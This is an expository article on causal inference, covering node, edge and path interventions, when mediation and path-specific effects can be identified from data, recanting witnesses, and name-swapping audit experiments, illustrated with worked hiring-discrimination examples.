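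Whether the condition holds depends on the outcome. Setting A→M and A→W to 1 while leaving A→Y alone is equivalent to setting the node A to 1 for the strength test, because A→Y cannot affect the test, but it is not equivalent for the hiring decision.

A path intervention is edge consistent for Y if, whenever it sets one path to Y, it also sets every other path to Y that begins with the same arrow to the same value. In the construction example, this means a₂ = a₄. Setting both A→M→Y and A→M→W→Y to 1 is edge consistent and is equivalent to setting A→M to 1, but setting A→M→Y to 0 and A→M→W→Y to 1 is not edge consistent. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition as a requirement that a single arrow out of the treatment have only one treatment value. When a permitted path and a forbidden path break this rule, the variable where they diverge is called a recanting witness,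 which here is M.

Both conditions depend only on the graph, not on the equations. If the analyst decided that having children does not affect strength and removed the arrow M→W, only three routes would remain. Each would start with a different arrow, so edge interventions could express every combination. The need for a path intervention therefore depends on whether having children affects strength, and the two sides in a dispute might well disagree about that.

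An expanded graph also shows this boundary. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) gives each arrow out of A its own copy of A, so that an edge intervention on the original graph becomes a node intervention on the copies. This works for path-specific responses as long as there is no recanting witness. In the construction example, the copy of A that points to M can have only one value. To separate A→M→Y from A→M→W→Y, the analyst would have to copy M as well, giving each applicant one number of children that the agency sees and another that affects the test.

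Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that the same two conditions determine what an analyst can compute from data. Node-consistent interventions require only the weaker of two standard sets of assumptions, while other edge interventions require the stronger set. Path interventions that are not edge consistent require more than either set.

### Effects on people who received the treatment

Path interventions can also express effects on a group defined by what actually happened to its members. The effect of treatment on the treated compares the outcomes of people who received a treatment with the outcomes that the same people would have had without it:

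E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1].

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that this is of interest in tort cases, where the claimants were actually exposed to the alleged harm.

The average effect on the people who have an attribute can differ considerably from the average effect on everyone. In the earlier example of prior convictions, the average loss for everyone was 9 percentage points, from a hiring rate of 12.5% if nobody had a conviction. Half of the people have a conviction, so the 12.5% is an even average of the rates for the two halves. The employer hires people without convictions at a rate of 5.15%, so it would hire the others at a rate of 19.85% if they had none. It actually hires 5.95% of them, so their convictions lower their hiring rate by 13.9 points. This loss is greater than 9 points because almost all people with convictions are men, and this employer penalises a conviction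 much more heavily in men.

This arithmetic works for one variable with two values but fails with two successive treatments, because the first may affect who receives the second. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen give the example of a study in which researchers randomise the first treatment, T₁, and then measure the patient's health, H. Doctors use T₁ and H to choose a second treatment, T₂. The outcome Y depends on H and T₂.

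Suppose the goal of the study is to estimate the effect of both treatments among people grouped by the treatments they actually received. This requires the outcome under chosen values t₁ and t₂, which is Y(t₂, H(t₁)), together with the actual T₁ and T₂. But the actual T₂ was a response to the patient's actual health. If a patient did not receive the first treatment, became ill and so received the second, H must be the better health she would have had when we compute her outcome with the first treatment, but the poor health her doctors saw when we place her in the group that received the second. The paths T₁→H→Y and T₁→H→T₂ therefore carry different values of T₁ even though they begin with the same edge. No edge intervention can express this effect, although it looks like an ordinary one and the study has no unobserved confounding.

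One solution is to group patients by the second treatment they would have received if the first had been t₁. A node intervention can express this grouping, but Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen concede that the result may not be in the spirit of an effect on the treated, because it no longer uses the second treatment patients actually received.

They propose a compromise that they call the effect of treatment on the indirectly treated, which concerns people who did not receive the first treatment. The arrow T₁→H carries the value for treated patients, and T₁→T₂ carries the value for untreated ones. The second treatment is then the one doctors would have chosen if they had seen the health that the first treatment would have produced but knew the patient had not received it. For the patient in the example, the doctors would see someone in good health with no record of treatment. The outcome Y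 responds to the same good health and to a value of T₂ that the analyst chooses. The effect compares a summary of Y and T₂ in this situation with the same summary when T₁→H also carries the untreated value and the analyst chooses a baseline value of T₂ for Y.

H now has the same value for T₂ as for Y, so an edge intervention is enough. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen present the effect as hard to conceive of without a way to represent separate pathways. They give no practical decision that depends on it, and it is probably best seen as a demonstration of how much the notation can express.

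### What path interventions cannot express

Some causal questions fall outside the hierarchy. In the licence example, one reading of the direct effect was limited to people whose licence status would be the same whether they were men or women. These people form a principal stratum, defined by the condition that M(0) = M(1) for each person. Only one path leads from A to M, and a path intervention can assign only one value to that path, so the intervention can produce M(0) or M(1) but not both at once.

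The response Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(1))) contains both M(0) and M(1), but one goes to the agency and the other to the strength test, and Y combines the results. Membership in a principal stratum depends on the two values as a pair, and the recursion never has to return that pair.

The average effect within a principal stratum can still equal a simpler effect. In the licence example, it equalled the controlled direct effect for the licence status that the group shared. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain that this happens when the noise affecting the licence is independent of the noise affecting hiring, because knowing someone's stratum then gives no further information about how the employer would respond to them with a given licence status. Two node interventions then give the size of the effect.

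### Extensions to policies and networks

The interventions described so far set variables to constants. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) replaces the constant with a policy, a rule that chooses a value from a person's characteristics, and allows different arrows to follow different rules. Its example is HIV treatment, where a drug affects the outcome both chemically and through how reliably patients take it. If C stands for the patient's characteristics and f for the policy, the response is

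Y(f(C), M(a, C), C).

The policy chooses the drug for its chemical effect, while adherence, M, stays at the level it would have under a reference drug a. This could help a clinic that has another way to control adherence. *Identification of Personalized Effects Associated with Causal Pathways* (Shpitser and Sherman, 2018) gives a general algorithm for deciding when data can determine such responses.

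*A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, by Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, extends Pearl's rules for do(a) to nested counterfactuals, with algorithmic fairness as one application. The hierarchy is also used in physics, where *Quantum nonclassicality from causal data fusion* (2024) finds four causal structures in which edge interventions can reveal nonclassical behaviour that node interventions would miss. It leaves path interventions to future work.

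Research on networks uses similar terms for a different kind of intervention. Sherman and Shpitser (2020), in *Intervening on Network Ties*, study the effects of creating or cutting a tie between two people in a social network. Chen, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Connections as treatment*, call this kind of change an edge intervention, but their edges are transport links, friendships or collaborations, and the treatment is whether the edge exists. In the hierarchy of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, an intervention leaves every arrow of the causal graph in place and changes only the values the arrows carry.

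## When each kind of intervention can be computed from observed data

The examples so far came with structural equations, so we could compute any response by substitution. A researcher studying a real employer has only records of each applicant's sex, licence status and outcome. Whether those records determine a response depends on the kind of intervention and on what the researcher assumes about responses that nobody observes. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen compare two causal models that can share a graph but make different assumptions.

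### Two causal models for one graph

On the hiring graph, the single-world model assumes that, for every choice of a and m, the variables

A, M(a) and Y(a, m)

are mutually independent. With two values for sex and two for the licence, this amounts to four statements, one of which is that A, M(0) and Y(0, 1) are independent. The independence of A from the other two means that nothing confounds sex. The independence of M(0) and Y(0, 1) means that people who would have a licence as men are no more likely than anyone else to get the job if the employer treats everybody as a man with a licence. Each statement concerns a single setting of the variables, or one "world".

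The multiple-worlds model assumes that three whole groups of responses are mutually independent:

- A
- M(0) and M(1)
- Y(0, 0), Y(0, 1), Y(1, 0) and Y(1, 1)

Responses within a group may depend on each other in any way. The model includes all the single-world assumptions and adds others, such as the independence of M(0) and Y(1, 1). Here M(0) is the applicant's licence status as a man, and Y(1, 1) is how the employer would treat the same applicant as a woman with a licence. This kind of assumption is called cross-world independence.

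Robins developed the single-world model. The multiple-worlds model is Pearl's system of structural equations with independent noise terms. Shpitser and colleagues explain the connection by treating a noise term as a list of responses. The noise in the equation for the licence is the pair M(0) and M(1), and the noise in the equation for hiring is all four values of Y(a, m). If the noise terms are independent, so are the lists. The hiring example satisfied the multiple-worlds model because each applicant had two independent random numbers.

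In the hiring graph, whose three variables are binary, the single-world model places 14 constraints on the joint distribution of the responses and the multiple-worlds model places 108. Shpitser and colleagues report that the difference, 94, rises to 32,423 for four binary variables when every pair is joined by an arrow, as in the construction example.

### Why an experiment can test only one of them

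An ideal experiment could test every single-world assumption. The experimenter records a person's natural value of A and an instant later sets A to a. She records the value of M that follows, sets M to m and records Y. She then has A, M(a) and Y(a, m) for the same person, and with enough people she can check whether the three are independent. Shpitser and colleagues stress that the test requires seeing a variable's natural value just before changing it.

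The same experiment cannot test whether M(0) is independent of Y(1, 1). After setting A to 0 and observing M(0), the experimenter would have to return the person to the starting state and set A to 1 to learn Y(1, 1). For most people and most treatments, researchers cannot observe both responses, but Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention exceptions. An engineer can run a logic gate in a digital circuit twice from the same state, and in some special experimental designs researchers can argue that they have seen both responses.

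A variation on the hiring example shows how much can depend on the untestable part. Suppose that 60% of applicants have some hidden trait, unrelated to their sex. As men, applicants would have a licence if and only if they had the trait. As women, 40% would have a licence regardless of the trait. The employer ignores the trait in men, but treats women as follows:

| | Hiring probability with a licence | Hiring probability without a licence |
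|---|---|---|
| Women with the trait | 0.5 | 0 |
| Women without the trait | 0 | 0.25 |

Overall, the employer hires 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of women with a licence and 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of women without one. These are the rates in the original example. All the other observable rates are also the same, and so is the result of any experiment that sets sex, the licence or both. But if the employer treated everyone as a woman while applicants kept the licences they would have had as men, everyone with the trait would have a licence and nobody else would. The hiring rate would be

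E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40,

compared with 0.22 in the original. The natural direct effect of being a woman changes from −0.16 to +0.02, so even its sign depends on an assumption that no experiment on these variables can test.

This variation satisfies the single-world model. The trait affects licences only among men and the employer's decision only for women, so the dependence does not appear under any single setting of A. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen use the same construction in a proof, where hidden confounding cancels out under any one node intervention and appears only when one considers two settings together.

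Someone who prefers Pearl's model could reply that the original graph was wrong because it left out the trait, which is a common cause of M and Y. Pearl's framework does allow hidden common causes, and an analyst who suspects one can draw it. But no data or experiment on sex, licences and hiring would give her a reason to suspect this one, so she has to argue for its absence from what she knows about how people get licences and how the employer decides. She may be able to do this in a particular case. A trait as strange as the one above is hard to believe in, but milder versions seem less far-fetched, such as a kind of confidence that helps men get training and affects how employers see women.

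### Node interventions and the extended g-formula

Under the single-world model, the data determine the response to every node intervention. If the analyst sets a group of variables **A** to the values **a**, the distribution of the outcomes **Y** is

P(**Y**(**a**) = **y**) = Σ ∏_V P(v | **a**_{pa(V) ∩ **A**}, **v**_{pa(V) \ **A**}).

This is the extended g-formula. For each variable V in the graph, the product includes the probability of its value v given the values of its parents, pa(V). This probability uses the value from **a** for any parent the analyst has set, and the value from **v**, the list of values under consideration, for any other parent. The sum runs over all values of the variables that are not outcomes.

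In the hiring graph, setting A to a gives

P(Y(a) = y) = Σ_{a″, m} P(a″) P(m | a) P(y | a, m).

The value a″ is the applicant's actual sex. It appears only in the first factor, because the intervention has replaced it everywhere else, so the probabilities P(a″) add to 1 and drop out. With the figures from the example, the formula gives the hiring rates of 0.38 and 0.18 that we computed earlier from the equations.

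The formula is called "extended" because it can keep a″ instead of summing over it. It then gives the joint distribution of a person's actual A and their response Y(a), which an analyst needs to compute a treatment's effect on the people who received it. The ordinary g-formula covers only outcomes that are not among the variables the analyst sets.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen take their definitions of the two models from Richardson (2013), *Single World Intervention Graphs (SWIGs)*, which also introduces a way to see these assumptions in a diagram. To draw the diagram, one splits the node A in two. The first half keeps A's natural value and any arrows into A, and the second half holds the assigned value a and all the arrows out. The variables after the split are responses such as M(a) and Y(a), and the standard graphical rules for independence apply to them.

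### Edge interventions and the mediation formula

The extended g-formula also covers node-consistent edge interventions, which give each variable a single value on all the arrows that matter for the outcome. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen proved in 2016 that, under the single-world model, the data determine the response to an edge intervention if and only if it is node consistent. Setting A→Y to 1 and A→M to 0 is not node consistent because it gives A two different values, and the example of the hidden trait shows why the data don't determine the response.

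The multiple-worlds model is strong enough for all edge interventions. If an edge intervention assigns values 𝔞 to a set of arrows α, then

P(**V**(𝔞) = **v**) = ∏_V P(v | 𝔞_{arrows of α into V}, **v**_{other parents of V}).

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call this the edge g-formula. It differs from the extended g-formula in one respect: the same variable can have different values in different factors. In the hiring graph, with a on A→Y and a′ on A→M, the product is

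P(a″) P(m | a′) P(y | a, m).

Summing over a″ and m and taking the average of Y gives

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_m E[Y | a, m] P(m | a′).

Setting both arrows to a′ gives E[Y(a′)] = Σ_m E[Y | a′, m] P(m | a′). Subtracting the second expression from the first produces the mediation formula for the natural direct effect:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)] = Σ_m {E[Y | a, m] − E[Y | a′, m]} P(m | a′).

A more direct derivation, which *Graphical models for mediation analysis* gives for the whole distribution of Y, shows exactly where the untestable assumption enters:

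1. By the rules of probability, E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] P(M(a′) = m).
2. Cross-world independence allows us to drop the condition M(a′) = m, which leaves Σ_m E[Y(a, m)] P(M(a′) = m).
3. Single-world independence and consistency turn E[Y(a, m)] into E[Y | a, m], and P(M(a′) = m) into P(m | a′).

Two randomised trials could replace the third step. One would set sex and the licence together and measure hiring, and the other would set sex and measure licences. Pearl called this "experimental" identification. The second step would still be needed, because the trials do not measure how the two results are related within the same person.

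If background characteristics C, such as age, affect the licence and hiring, the analyst applies the formula among people with the same C and then averages:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_{c, m} E[Y | a, m, c] P(m | a′, c) P(c).

The formula also requires records for every combination of characteristics it uses. If some men of a given age have a licence but no woman of that age does, the records can't show how the employer treats licensed women of that age. With many background characteristics, some combinations will almost inevitably have no records, so analysts usually fit models instead of counting. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe an estimator that uses three models: one for hiring given sex, licence and background, one for the licence given sex and background, and one for sex given background. It converges to the right answer if any two of the three models are correct. They note that such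 estimators existed only for special cases of the edge g-formula.

The formula extends to more complicated graphs without new ideas. In the construction example, suppose for now that the number of children M and the hiring decision Y have no hidden common cause. If A→Y carries a₁, A→M carries a₂ and A→W carries a₃, the average response is

Σ_{m, w} P(m | a₂) P(w | a₃, m) E[Y | a₁, m, w].

A tribunal that permits only the route A→W→Y would set a₁ and a₂ to 0 and a₃ to 1. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies an effect of this form. Computing it requires records of M as well as W, because M affects both W and Y, even though the route through M is not of interest. The paper's title refers to the harder case where M is unrecorded.

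Researchers who object to cross-world assumptions can instead find separate components of A that an experimenter could set independently, as in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*.

### Path interventions and the recanting witness

The edge g-formula also covers edge-consistent path interventions, which give a single value to all the relevant routes that share a first arrow. The second main theorem of 2016 is that, under the multiple-worlds model, the data determine the response to a path intervention if and only if it is edge consistent. The results for the two models are:

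| Intervention | Single-world model | Multiple-worlds model |
|---|---|---|
| Node, or node-consistent edge | Extended g-formula | Extended g-formula |
| Edge, not node consistent | Not identified | Edge g-formula |
| Path, not edge consistent | Not identified | Not identified |

A graph with one arrow is enough to show the cause of the failure in the last row. The multiple-worlds model assumes that M(0) and M(1) are independent of other variables' responses, but it assumes nothing about how they depend on each other. In the licence example, 60% of applicants would have a licence as men and 40% as women. The structural equations we used implied that 40% would have one in both cases. If two separate random numbers determined whether each person would have a licence as a man and as a woman, only 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% would have one in both cases. Both versions satisfy the multiple-worlds model and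 imply the same data.

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the outcome depends on only one of the two values. But if one path out of M carries M(1) and another carries M(0), the outcome can depend on both. In an example with a fair coin, U, the difference can be made arbitrarily large.

Suppose that A is an applicant's sex, and that M is which of two training courses the applicant took, coded 0 or 1. A reference letter, W, names the course but is wrong 10% of the time. The firm sees both the course and the letter and flags the application, Y = 1, if they disagree. Consider two models of how people choose a course:

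- In the first model, M = U. Sex has no effect on the choice.
- In the second model, M = U xor A, which means that M equals U for men and the opposite of U for women. Everyone would have taken the other course had they been of the other sex.

In both models, half of the men and half of the women take each course. The letters are wrong equally often, and the firm flags 10% of applications from each sex. The two models therefore produce the same data. An experiment that set people's sex would not distinguish the models either, because the new choices would still be split evenly between the courses.

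Suppose that A→M→Y carries 1 and A→M→W→Y carries 0. The firm sees the course that the applicant would have taken as a woman, while the letter describes the course that the same applicant would have taken as a man. In the first model these courses are always the same, so the firm finds a disagreement and flags the application only when the letter is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. In the second model the courses always differ, so the firm flags the 90% of applications whose letters are correct. The average of Y is therefore 0.1 in the first model and 0.9 in the second, and we cannot determine which model is right from any amount of data on A, M, W and Y.

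Both models satisfy the multiple-worlds assumptions, since the coin and the errors in the letters are independent. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove the general theorem similarly. They find two models with the same data but different responses in a very small graph, then show that the problem persists when that graph is part of a larger one.

The variable M in this example is a recanting witness. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl introduced the term in 2005 and proved that, in a graph without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable under the multiple-worlds model if and only if there is no recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains the name by comparing M to a witness who testifies along one route that A had one value, then retracts that testimony along the other route and gives a different value.

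This problem can arise even in a well-run trial. The same chapter discusses the Job Search Intervention Study, which randomly assigned 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on job-search skills and 552 to a control group that received a booklet. The researchers wanted to know how much of the workshops' effect on depression came from people finding jobs. But the workshops may also have increased participants' confidence, which could help them find a job and could improve their mental health directly. The effect through jobs includes the route from confidence to jobs but excludes the direct route from confidence to mental health. Confidence is therefore a recanting witness, and the effect through jobs can't be computed from the trial data even though the workshops were randomised. The researchers could still estimate the combined effect through confidence and jobs, or the effect through jobs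 that does not also pass through confidence.

The construction agency presents the same problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with the same four routes and changes them one at a time. In the notation used here, with every route starting at 0, the steps are:

| Route changed | Response after the change | Identified |
|---|---|---|
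| None | Y(0, M(0), W(0, M(0))) | Yes |
| A→Y | Y(1, M(0), W(0, M(0))) | Yes |
| A→M→Y | Y(1, M(1), W(0, M(0))) | No |
| A→M→W→Y | Y(1, M(1), W(0, M(1))) | Yes |
| A→W→Y | Y(1, M(1), W(1, M(1))) | Yes |

Each effect is the difference between two successive responses. If there is no hidden common cause, the data are therefore enough to compute the effect of the agency's response to sex and the effect of sex on strength. They are also enough to compute the combined effect of the two routes that pass through the number of children, but not how much each route contributes. A tribunal that forbids the route A→M→Y but permits A→M→W→Y needs to know these separate contributions. The combined effect is enough if the tribunal permits both routes or forbids both.

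The difficulty also affects some questions that do not seem to be about routes. In the earlier study of two successive treatments, the effect on people grouped by the treatments they actually received depends on two values of the same patient's health, a pair like M(0) and M(1). This effect is not identified under either model, even though the study has no hidden confounding. The effect on the indirectly treated does not depend on such a pair, and it is identified under the multiple-worlds model but not the single-world model.

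### Hidden variables and recanting districts

So far, every variable in the graph has been observed. Now suppose that conscientiousness, which nobody has recorded, helps applicants get a licence and also makes the employer more likely to hire them. If sex is unconfounded, the total effect of sex on hiring is still the difference between the hiring rates of men and women. The mediation formula fails, however, because licensed applicants are more conscientious on average, so comparing them with unlicensed applicants no longer isolates the effect of the licence.

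Shpitser (2013), in *Counterfactual graphical models for longitudinal mediation analysis with unobserved confounding*, extended the earlier criterion to cases with hidden common causes by replacing single variables with districts. A district consists of an observed variable and every other observed variable linked to it by hidden common causes, either directly or through a chain. If conscientiousness is a hidden common cause of the licence M and the decision Y, then M and Y are in the same district.

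To apply the criterion, an analyst removes A from the graph, keeps only Y and the variables that can affect it, and finds the districts. A district is recanting if a chosen route and a route outside the chosen set both enter it by an arrow from A, whether or not they share the same arrow. In the hiring graph with hidden conscientiousness, A→Y and A→M both enter the district of M and Y. Giving these arrows different values makes the district recanting, so the natural direct effect is not identified.

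If there is no recanting district, the nested response has the distribution

P(Y = y) = Σ ∏_D P(d | do(𝔞_{arrows from A into D}, other parents of D)).

The formula has one factor for each district D, where d lists the values of the variables in D, and it sums over the values of all variables except Y. It has the same form as the edge g-formula, except that the value of A can differ between districts but not within one. Each factor is the result of an ordinary node intervention.

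Even when an effect can be expressed in terms of node interventions, the results of those interventions must still be computed from observed data. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* therefore adds a second condition, that the data determine the total effect of A. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) makes a similar distinction, describing the recanting-district criterion as a test of whether an effect can be expressed in terms of node interventions. An effect can pass this test and still not be computable from observed data because a hidden variable confounds A.

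In Nabi and Shpitser's version of the construction graph, the number of children and the hiring decision have a hidden common cause. Removing A leaves two districts, one containing M and Y and the other containing only W. The effect through A→W→Y is identified because the analyst changes the value of A only for W and keeps A→M and A→Y at the same baseline. The formula is the one above with a₁ = a₂ = 0 and a₃ = 1. The analyst cannot separate the agency's response to sex from the routes through children, because A→Y and A→M enter the same district. A tribunal that objects equally to all of those routes does not need to separate them.

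A hidden cause shared by mediator and outcome does not always prevent a split, either. Imagine that sex affects who gets a licence only by affecting who takes a training course, L, and that the course affects hiring only through the licence. Conscientiousness may still influence both the licence and hiring. L is now a district of its own, and if sex is unconfounded then

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_l E[Y | a, l] P(l | a′).

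The formula now uses the course in place of the licence. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen point out that the usual advice, which requires an unconfounded mediator and outcome, is too cautious. But the new conditions are demanding, because the course must carry the whole effect of sex on licences, and no hidden variable may connect the course with the licence or with hiring. An analyst can check part of this, because sex should not predict who has a licence among people with the same value of L. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* expresses doubt that many variables will meet these conditions in practice.

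Hidden variables also lead to a curious overlap between total effects and effects along an arrow. Suppose that A is a prior conviction, that half of the applicants have one, and that the hiring figures are the same as in the licence example. In one model the employer responds to convictions directly. An analyst sets only the arrow A→M to 0, so everyone has the licence chances of a person without a conviction while the employer responds to their actual record. The employer hires an average of 40% of people with a licence and 15% of people without one, so the response is

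0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

In another model, the employer never looks at convictions, but a hidden factor such as the applicant's neighbourhood affects both convictions and hiring. The total effect is then identified by what Pearl calls the front-door formula:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_{a′} E[Y | a′, m] P(a′).

With a = 0, this also gives 0.30, by the same calculation. In the first model, 0.30 is the hiring rate if convictions stopped affecting licences but the employer still responded to them. In the second, it is the hiring rate if nobody had a conviction, so a reader needs the graph to interpret the number. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that this correspondence holds for a whole class of graphs with hidden variables.

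### The exception for linear models

All these limits apply to models that do not specify the form of the structural equations. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that if the equations are linear and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, the data determine the response to every path intervention, including those with a recanting witness.

A linear equation fixes the relation between M(0) and M(1). If M = 3 + 2A + U, then M(1) = M(0) + 2 for every person, so either value determines the other. The effect along a route is then the product of the coefficients on its arrows. In the construction example, if being a woman added two children for everyone, the 8 points lost along A→M→W→Y would be the product of that route's three coefficients, and an analyst could estimate each one by regression.

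Linearity excludes cases like the second model of the training courses, where being a woman rather than a man changed M by +1 for half of the people and by −1 for the other half. Because these effects average to zero, fitting a linear model would give an estimate of zero for the effect of sex on the choice of course. That estimate is correct for everyone in the first model but wrong for everyone in the second.

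The assumption that sex changes everybody's number of children by the same amount is plainly false, even if it fits the averages for men and women well. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, people who used mediation analysis long overlooked the cross-world problem because they made strict assumptions about the form of the equations. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen leave open whether some less restrictive model would also identify every path intervention.

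## What an edge intervention on race or sex would be in practice

The edge g-formula can predict the result of an edge intervention on sex, but it does not specify how to carry one out. In 2010, James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed looking for parts of a treatment that act along different arrows, so that an experimenter could set each part separately. The idea works well for cigarettes, but for race and sex it works much better for some arrows than for others.

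### Splitting a treatment into parts

Let A be whether a person smokes, M whether they have high blood pressure and Y whether they have a heart attack. Suppose that nicotine, N, affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other contents of smoke, O, harm the heart without affecting blood pressure. Every smoker now takes in both and every non-smoker takes in neither, so A, N and O always have the same value. The arrow A→M becomes A→N→M, and A→Y becomes A→O→Y.

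Setting A→Y to 1 and A→M to 0 now has a practical meaning, which is giving people cigarettes without nicotine. The edge intervention on smoking has become a node intervention on its two components:

Y(1, M(0)) = Y(n = 0, o = 1).

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* observes that Pearl often used stories like this to show why natural direct effects matter, and that nobody manipulates the mediator in these stories.

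An ordinary trial of smoking cessation can predict what nicotine-free cigarettes would do, although nobody in the trial smoked one. People who take in no nicotine should have the blood pressure of non-smokers. At any given blood pressure, people who take in the other contents of smoke should have a smoker's risk of a heart attack. Hence

E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] = Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m] P(m | A = 0).

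This is the mediation formula again, but deriving it on the expanded graph requires only the single-world model. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can also test the prediction by randomly assigning them.

Without components, the single-world model gives only a range for the natural direct effect. When M and Y each have two values, the same work gives the narrowest range that the data allow. In the hiring example, the range for the natural direct effect of being a woman is −0.38 to +0.02. The effect in the earlier variation with a hidden trait was at the top of this range.

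That trait was contrived, but *An Interventionist Approach* also describes a more realistic case, a pair of hypothetical studies of river blindness. Some residents of a poor district join a randomised trial of the drug ivermectin. The trial runs a clinic to treat a side effect that can damage sight. Other residents can buy the drug from local shops but have no clinic. Here A is being in the trial, M is taking the drug and Y is poor vision.

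Some residents are keener on medical care than others. Outside the trial, keen residents take the drug more often, but keenness affects their vision only through the drug. Inside the trial, keen residents use the clinic more, but the drug is assigned at random. The relationship between the drug and vision is therefore unconfounded in both groups. Yet keenness affects both M(0), whether a person would take the drug outside the trial, and Y(1, m), their vision with a clinic available. As a result, the mediation formula generally gives the wrong answer for the effect of a clinic on people who choose the drug for themselves. No experiment on A and M would reveal the error. Researchers could reveal it by opening a clinic for residents outside the trial, because the clinic is a component of A that they can set separately.

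### What the split assumes

The components must be real things. An analyst can always draw two copies of A and label them N and O, but nobody could run a trial on them without knowing what they stand for. Each component must also act only along its own arrow. If nicotine also damaged the heart directly, removing it would change more than the effect through blood pressure. A trial with four groups, one for each combination of N and O, could detect such a direct effect on average.

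The right formula can also depend on what each component affects. Suppose smoking affects a third variable, L, which affects both blood pressure and the heart. If only nicotine affects L, one formula gives the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes from the existing data. If only the other contents affect L, a different formula does. If both affect L, the existing data do not determine the effect, although the four-group trial would still measure it.

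Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, object that the testable assumptions do not justify calling the result an indirect effect. A trial can show that a component has no average effect along the arrow it is not supposed to act through. But saying that its effect runs through the mediator requires assuming that it has no such effect on any individual, which no trial can check.

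A further variation on the hiring example shows the problem. Applicants fall into two halves:

- In the first half, 80% would have a licence as men and 40% as women. If the employer treats them as women, it hires 10% of them with or without a licence.
- In the second half, 40% would have a licence, and the same people would have it as men or as women. If the employer treats them as women, it hires 50% of those with a licence and 10% of the rest.

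The employer hires 38% of men whether or not they have a licence. Nobody in either half loses a job because sex affected their licence. The average figures for women are still the same as in the original example, and the mediation formula gives an indirect effect of −0.04. A trial of separate components could give the same figure if the component meant to affect only the employer also changed who got licences without changing how many people did.

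Such exact cancellation is implausible, and someone choosing a policy may care only about the average effect of each component. But a woman who claims that she lost a job through a particular route is making a claim about an individual, so Chen and Lin's objection applies.

### Changing the value that one recipient sees

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes experiments that change the value of a variable for only some of its effects. In one example, software issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises cars of certain colours. Colour could also affect speed, because other drivers may react differently to a red car. The auditors edit footage of a blue car to make the car red. The software's decision is then the nested counterfactual Y(red, M(blue)), its response to a red car driven as a blue one.

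They call this counterfactual randomisation. It amounts to physically carrying out an edge intervention. To do this, the experimenter must be able to edit whatever carries the information to the recipient, such as the pixels in the footage.

Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that one person or object can go through each causal process only once. From this they derive that even an experimenter who could edit every arrow separately could not sample a response that requires the same variable under two different conditions. Y(1, M(0)) can be sampled, because it uses only one value of M. The construction agency's Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(1))) cannot, because it requires the number of children that the same applicant would have had as a man and as a woman. When there is a recanting witness, the response therefore can be neither calculated nor sampled in such an experiment.

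In their fairness example, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. The college wants to ensure that an applicant who passes the admission screen but fails the aid screen would also have failed the aid screen had they been of another race. An ordinary experiment puts the same name on the application sent to both models, but the college can send each model a different name.

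In simulations of 1,000 pairs of models, training penalised unfairness using either ordinary experiments or the split-name measure. With ordinary experiments, nearly half of the models broke the college's requirement by more than five percentage points. With the split-name measure, almost all met it. The example assumes that only the name reveals an applicant's race, an assumption that Raghavan and Bareinboim think is more defensible for highly standardised applications.

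Two later papers build on this work. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies what else an analyst can compute from the data such experiments supply. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies the same ability to choosing better actions, and requires the analyst to state which edits are actually possible.

### Swapping names on job applications

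Economists made this kind of edit long before it had a name. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés with names typical of either Black or white Americans to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points in a larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms.

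In the original hiring example, suppose employers learn an applicant's sex only from the name. If an experimenter put women's names on the men's real applications, employers would hire 22% of the men instead of 38%. If she put men's names on the women's applications, employers would hire 32% of the women instead of 18%. The 22% and 32% rates correspond to the nested responses Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)), which previously required a cross-world assumption. The experiment needs no such assumption because each applicant already has the licence status that goes with their actual sex.

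If the hidden trait was visible in the applications, the experiment would also expose it, because the men's applications would succeed 40% of the time with women's names.

The experimenter also doesn't have to show that sex causes differences in licences. When all the applications have women's names, those from men still do four points better, and an analyst can report this as a difference in qualifications, whatever caused it.

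Most such experiments use invented résumés, so they measure an average of controlled direct effects rather than the natural direct effect among real applicants. The weights in that average depend on which résumés the researchers chose. In the hiring example, the effect of a woman's name would be −0.15 if half of the invented applicants had a licence, and larger if more of them did.

### An audit of fourteen language models

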